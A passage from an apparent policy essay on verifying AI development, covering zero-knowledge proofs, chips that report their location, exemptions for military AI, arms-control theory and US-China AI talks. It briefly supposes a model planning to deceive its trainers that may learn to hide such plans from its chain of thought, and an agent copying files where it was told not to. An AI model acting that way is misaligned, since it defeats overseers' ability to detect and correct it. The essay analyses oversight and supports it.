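A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the secret inputs. A developer could prove that a model with a given hash got a given score or was trained on a given dataset. Anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer or taking a random sample. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer that adapts an existing model publishes hashes of the starting model, the data and the training rules, along with a proof that the finished model was produced from them.

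The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one training update for a model with 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update for a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day to prove, and training involves many thousands of updates. More computers would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Proving only a model's answers takes much less computation than proving its training, but Schnabl and colleagues still describe it as orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are therefore still at the research stage, and a developer could not yet reasonably be blamed for refusing to use them.

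### Chips that report their location or use

Enclaves and training records cover only the systems that a developer discloses. Chips that log their own activity could help reveal undisclosed systems. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records to show which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track sales of AI chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. The plan would not cover consumer devices.

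*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in June 2025 that saving weights on the chip was moderately feasible and one to five years away. Location reporting was closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but had not released it.

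The method works because a signal in optical fibre can travel only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Its owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat a location check by putting the key in a computer near the server and moving the chip to another continent. The attacks on enclaves in 2025 show that people with physical access can extract secrets from protected hardware, and the owner of a smuggled chip can take as long as he likes to try.

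Another objection is surveillance. A chip manufacturer, or its government, could learn from reports of computing use when a customer started to train a new model and roughly how large it was. Shavit's snapshots stay on the chip until an inspector comes, which reveals less than continuous reporting. Foreign buyers may still suspect that a chip that can report its location can also do other things. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A buyer cannot easily check for back doors by inspecting a chip, because much of its design and lowest-level software is secret.

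Even if 50,000 chips report correctly, an inspector still needs sales records from the supply chain to know whether the company owns another 10,000. Older chips may be unable to report at all. The amount of computing power also doesn't reveal its purpose, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### What people still have to do

Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training while it is under way. According to MINT Research's summary of the proposal, evaluators would examine how the developer responded to each warning sign. This part could not be automated. Suppose a model's chain of thought shows it planning to deceive its trainers, and the staff respond by training it on more pleasant examples. After several rounds, the alarming text disappears. The model may have stopped planning deception or only stopped writing about it. Every training step could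 still pass a check that reruns it, so an evaluator would have to ask the staff what they saw, what they thought the new examples would do, and whether anyone objected.

If a week of monitoring records is missing, a program can't determine whether an engineer made a mistake or a manager ordered the monitor off. An evaluator can compare people's accounts and ask for the messages they sent at the time, but OpenAI's agreements withhold that kind of access.

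The parties also have to agree on what to measure. MLCommons working groups had to define the hazards in AILuminate and decide which answers count as violations before any enclave could run the test. There is no comparable set of definitions for subversion. If an agent copies a file to a place it was told not to use, one evaluator may call it an attempt to escape and another a clumsy way to finish the task. An enclave can count such events without revealing the logs, but only after the developer and the evaluator agree on a definition.

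## Verification between states, and of governments' own AI

Governments ask developers to open their records to outsiders, but they have mostly exempted their own military and intelligence AI from similar checks. A rival state would probably worry most about those systems.

### What governments exempt

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* extends this exemption to private contractors and to systems used "with or without modification". An army can therefore buy a commercial system and use it to pick targets without following the Act, although the seller must still follow it for civilian customers.

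According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, legislators made the exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and because they considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. International law restricts how armies fight, but no international body inspects their AI. The boundary of the exemption is also unclear. Verfassungsblog, a legal scholars' blog, argued that the exemption departs from earlier EU case law, and that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is covered by the Act.

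In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The rules exclude AI in national security systems, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, and Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes exclusions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excused the same two groups from listing their AI uses, which other agencies had to do by December 2025. Civilian agencies make the final decision on whether their own systems are "high-impact" and so need extra safeguards. President Biden had covered national security uses in a separate White House memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which combined faster adoption with protection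 for rights and privacy. President Trump has since revoked the order that called for the memorandum.

Britain's Ministry of Defence also writes and applies its own rules for military AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of some services offered to the public, but they do not cover organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public. There is no public record of anyone outside the Chinese state reviewing its armed forces' AI.

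Defence and intelligence AI gets some review from outside the agency that runs it. Congress's audit office has criticised the Pentagon's inventory of its AI projects. American inspectors general can read classified files, and congressional committees can demand briefings. In Britain, an independent commissioner with experience as a senior judge oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers, which may involve AI. But neither country is known to let an outside evaluator like METR examine its military AI and publish the findings.

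Governments refuse independent verification of their own AI mainly to protect secrets. An enemy that read a report on how an army's AI recognises tanks would learn how to hide its own. This is a better reason than protecting most trade secrets, but it supports using reviewers with security clearances rather than refusing review altogether. A cleared domestic reviewer could reassure a country's own legislators but not a rival state, which would assume that the reviewer works for the government that cleared her.

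### How much inspection rivals can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so, because inspectors who check compliance also learn things that would help in a war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could prove that it was complying by giving inspectors enough access.

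In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state would rather comply, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. It must also reveal little enough that the second state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build weapons to exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring is acceptable to both states.

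A simplified example that counts future gains at their full value shows how this can happen. Suppose a war or arms race would leave the two states worse off by 40 in total. The inspected state can spend 4 on secret arming, which has a 20% chance in each round of producing a weapon worth 100 to it. Arming is worth 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16, before counting what the state loses when the agreement ends. To reward compliance, the other state can offer at most the 40 that peace saves. If the inspected state arms, it loses this reward when the weapon appears or when monitoring detects the work first. With a detection chance of *d*, its expected loss is 40 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*), which is at least 16 when *d* is at least 25%.

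Now suppose that inspections also give the inspecting state an advantage in war. The agreement then survives only if the 40 that peace saves is at least as large as the two states' combined gains from breaking it. The inspected state would gain 16 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the inspecting state can gain no more than 24 by exploiting what it knows. The table assumes that the inspecting state's gain rises in proportion to the chance of detection.

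| What perfect inspections would be worth to the inspecting state in a war | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest detection chance the inspected state can safely allow | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| 40 | 33% | 60% | Yes |
| 80 | 50% | 30% | No |

The minimum rises down the table because a state that could profit from war will offer less to avoid it. In the last row, both states would be better off if they both kept an agreement, but they cannot find an inspection that would make one safe.

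Several features of a technology affect these limits. Coe and Vaynman expect the minimum to be higher for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and the maximum to be lower where inspectors would see other secrets in the same buildings. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) similarly argues that cooperation depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely both armies and businesses use it.

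Verifying a limit on the size of AI data centres might take few inspectors, because a large data centre takes months or years to build, uses as much power as a town and is visible to satellites. A limit on what data centres do would need much closer inspection, because the same chips have many civilian and military uses. That inspection would often take place near valuable commercial and military secrets.

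### The evidence for the theory

A state can look guilty even when it has no active weapons programme to hide, as Iraq did. It obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that the most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

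Outsiders could misread an AI developer's refusal in the same way.

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers limited their battleships without agreeing to inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship being built years before it was finished. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The head of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned how little Britain had, it would have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

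Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming over two centuries. But they chose the cases themselves, and much of their evidence is what officials said they feared. An official who disliked an agreement for other reasons could still cite security. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence only because the inspections that would satisfy them are usually unsafe. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises her argument that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

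### Missiles, chemicals and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because many were on mobile launchers. Early in the negotiations, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

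The solution was to narrow the inspections. Each side could visit listed sites and keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their military's objections and concluded that the generals were mostly hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would barely affect the balance of power. When staff say that an evaluator's request threatens vital secrets, a company's directors could similarly ask whether disclosure would harm the company or mostly embarrass it.

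Private industry had a small part in the treaty. Soviet inspectors were stationed at a Utah plant owned by the military contractor Hercules, which depended on government orders and presumably had little choice but to accept them. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extends inspection to civilian companies. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit a selection of them, about 240 in a normal year, to check the declarations. American chemical companies hosted trial inspections while governments were still negotiating, and their trade association urged the Senate to ratify the Convention. The companies did not want the public to associate their industry with poison gas. They would also have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out, because the Convention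 restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The same association supported international weapons inspections several years before it required outside certification of Responsible Care, its own safety programme. The clear prospect of losing exports probably helps to explain the difference.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. No member has ever made such a demand. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, might find nothing, and might face a retaliatory demand. The power to challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. The investigators who blamed Syria for chemical attacks worked through special missions instead, and in 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

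The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Its members spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the first objection was that the inspections fell below the minimum, and the second was that they exceeded the maximum.

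American drug companies had opposed routine visits because a visitor could carry out a valuable microbe in a test tube, and an expert could learn a lot about a production process from the equipment and its layout. Even a thorough visit might prove little, since the same equipment can make a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, with time to sterilise it in between. The draft also failed because the US government had its own secret biodefence projects to protect and several other states objected to parts of the text.

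Biology is probably the closest of the three cases to AI, because people can do the forbidden work quickly, with ordinary equipment, and remove most of the evidence. Like drug companies, AI developers also derive much of their value from methods that a skilled visitor could remember and copy. However, today's most capable models need far more specialised equipment than a biological weapon, so AI inspectors have something large to look for.

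### Managed access

Governments made challenge inspections acceptable on paper through managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets that have nothing to do with the suspected breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a banned chemical;
- let inspectors choose a few rooms or buildings at random instead of seeing all of them;
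- in exceptional cases, admit only particular inspectors to an area.

A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. For example, a state that covers a machine might let inspectors measure the outside and swab the floor. Without this duty, states could use the right to restrict access to hide violations.

An AI laboratory could adapt these rules fairly easily, for example by letting inspectors pick 20 of its 1,000 server racks at random. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which keeps the architecture of its models off limits, already works similarly.

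Delay would be a bigger problem for inspecting AI than for inspecting chemical weapons. In a challenge inspection, up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory may detect long afterwards, but a developer could delete a model in minutes. Inspectors would need records that the developer could not alter later, such as hashes of its training checkpoints deposited in advance. They would also need a way to check that those records covered all of the developer's computers.

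### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Researchers have begun to design inspections for agreements that do not yet exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, considers rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. For example, a state might promise to test powerful models for risks to international security before deploying them widely. The proposal has six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through protected channels for whistleblowers.

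Several layers of verification can catch much more than one if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30% of violations independently, only about 3% (0.3³) get past all three. But if the inspected state controls the building, the chip supply and the families of potential whistleblowers, it might defeat several layers in the same operation, and the share missed would be much closer to 30%. According to the proposal, many of the devices still have to be built or tested against serious attacks.

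*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how states could verify three example policy goals. It concludes that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. If states cannot use the chips themselves to prove what was computed, inspectors can enter the data centre, count the machines and examine their connections and records. The paper therefore offers hope for strong verification if governments have enough political will. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues similarly found that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology.

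Coe and Vaynman's model implies a trade-off for inspections inside data centres. An inspector in the building detects more than a satellite does, but she also learns more about its defences and the work inside. Better devices would leak less for the same chance of detection, as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant did. Anyone optimistic about physical inspections therefore assumes that the secrets in the building are worth less to a rival than the agreement is. This may be true of a commercial data centre, but it is much less likely for one that also serves an army.

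States can partly choose where to put their AI work, so an agreement could require large training runs to take place in separate buildings with no military work. Inspectors could then see more without endangering other secrets. This would be less efficient, because companies and armies could no longer share the same computers. Rival states have not tried any of these proposals with each other, so the estimates of readiness are more about the tools than about whether any government would accept them.

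### The case against relying on treaties

The late strategist Colin Gray argued that states can agree to arms control only when they do not need it, because rivals who might fight will not give up the weapons that matter. In an August 2026 paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, cites Gray's work and argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps following agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

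The end of the INF Treaty gives this argument some support. Its inspections stopped in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019, and Russia denied the violation throughout. Detection alone did not bring Russia back into compliance. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine. A state can stop the checks when relations are at their worst and its rivals most want the information.

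Gray's argument goes too far, though. The United States and the Soviet Union were dangerous rivals in 1987, but they still destroyed a class of missiles. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement doesn't require trust or friendly intentions, as long as monitoring is good and reveals few secrets.

The speed of AI is a better reason for scepticism. Suppose that in the numerical example each round of secret work has a 40% chance of success instead of 20%. Arming is then worth 36 before punishment. Even if inspections reveal no secrets, the minimum chance of detection rises from 25% to 83%. If they do reveal some, the inspecting state must gain no more than 4 from exploiting them, down from 24. A state that could get a decisive AI system within months of breaking an agreement would therefore need very close inspection, which would leave it very unsafe. If training needed less compute, matters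 would be worse, because cheating would take fewer chips and a smaller building.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

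The US and Chinese governments agreed only to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or any other way to check what the other side reports.

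An incident channel could still help without inspections. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission in either country. The victim can often detect such a break-in itself, as Hugging Face did, so there is some evidence to compare with the other government's account. A government would have no such evidence about a dangerous incident that stayed inside a foreign laboratory.

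On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is not verification, but it could help later because two governments that use the same test can at least argue about the result.

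Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. China's news agency Xinhua gave a more general version, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding mainly extends that principle to other weapons.

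TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, what counts as a "major" military action, or how much a human must do. A promise to keep humans in charge would be among the hardest to verify. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is technically involved. To learn whether she makes a real decision, an inspector would need to see the command software, the training and the records of actual operations, all of which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival. The army could also change the software soon after the inspector left.

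The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details on what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His government had just tightened its restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the strains on the relationship.

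Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China could support. He said the United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A leader has reason to fear that inspections would reveal its methods to its rival, and a follower may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind. The November announcements are consistent with McGuire's view, since the governments added principles and plans but no checks.

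### How domestic checks affect international ones

Domestic checks could supply much of what an international agreement needs. Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share with each other. A government cannot warn a rival about an accident that a company has hidden from it. Audits would also produce trained inspectors, shared definitions and companies used to keeping records. Governments would need domestic laws to open private data centres to foreign inspectors, just as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to pass laws to open private plants.

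Published audits may reduce the need for foreign inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because each can learn a lot about the other from public sources. An open state facing a closed one gives away more information than it receives, which is why the United States pressed the more secretive Soviet Union to accept inspections. If American law required detailed public reports on AI and Chinese law did not, China would gain more from the reports than the United States would, and American officials might try to restrict them.

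Close ties between evaluators and governments could also hinder inspections abroad. The staff of AISI or CAISI would be obvious candidates for an international team, but a rival state would suspect them of spying because the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq. It would want inspectors from a body that neither side controlled, but Coe and Vaynman warn that such a body helps only if both states trust it to report violations and keep out spies. Domestic audit files are another risk, because a foreign intelligence service that stole them would learn about several developers' weaknesses at once.

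The exemptions for military AI are probably the biggest obstacle to verification between states. If an agreement covered only companies, a government could move forbidden work into its armed forces, where neither domestic auditors nor foreign inspectors would have access. If it also covered the armed forces, inspectors would ask for access that governments have denied even to independent evaluators at home.

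| | Checks on companies | Checks on states |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | Legislatures, courts and regulators can compel access once a law gives them the power | None that can reliably compel a great power; five states can veto action by the UN Security Council |
| What the verifier checks | Models, safeguards, internal use and company procedures | Data centres, chip stocks, training runs and possibly military uses |
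| Secrets at stake | Training methods, customer data and weaknesses in safeguards | The same, plus military plans, capabilities and intelligence sources |
| Right to leave | A company can end a voluntary arrangement when its terms allow; it can escape a law only by leaving the market or falling outside the law's scope | Most arms treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, and a state can simply stop cooperating |
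| Publication | A contract or law decides, usually with redactions | Detailed findings usually go only to governments or the treaty's own organisation |
| Response to cheating | Fines, lawsuits, suspended releases and lost customers, where the law or the market provides them | Protests, sanctions, withdrawal from the agreement, a renewed arms race or war |
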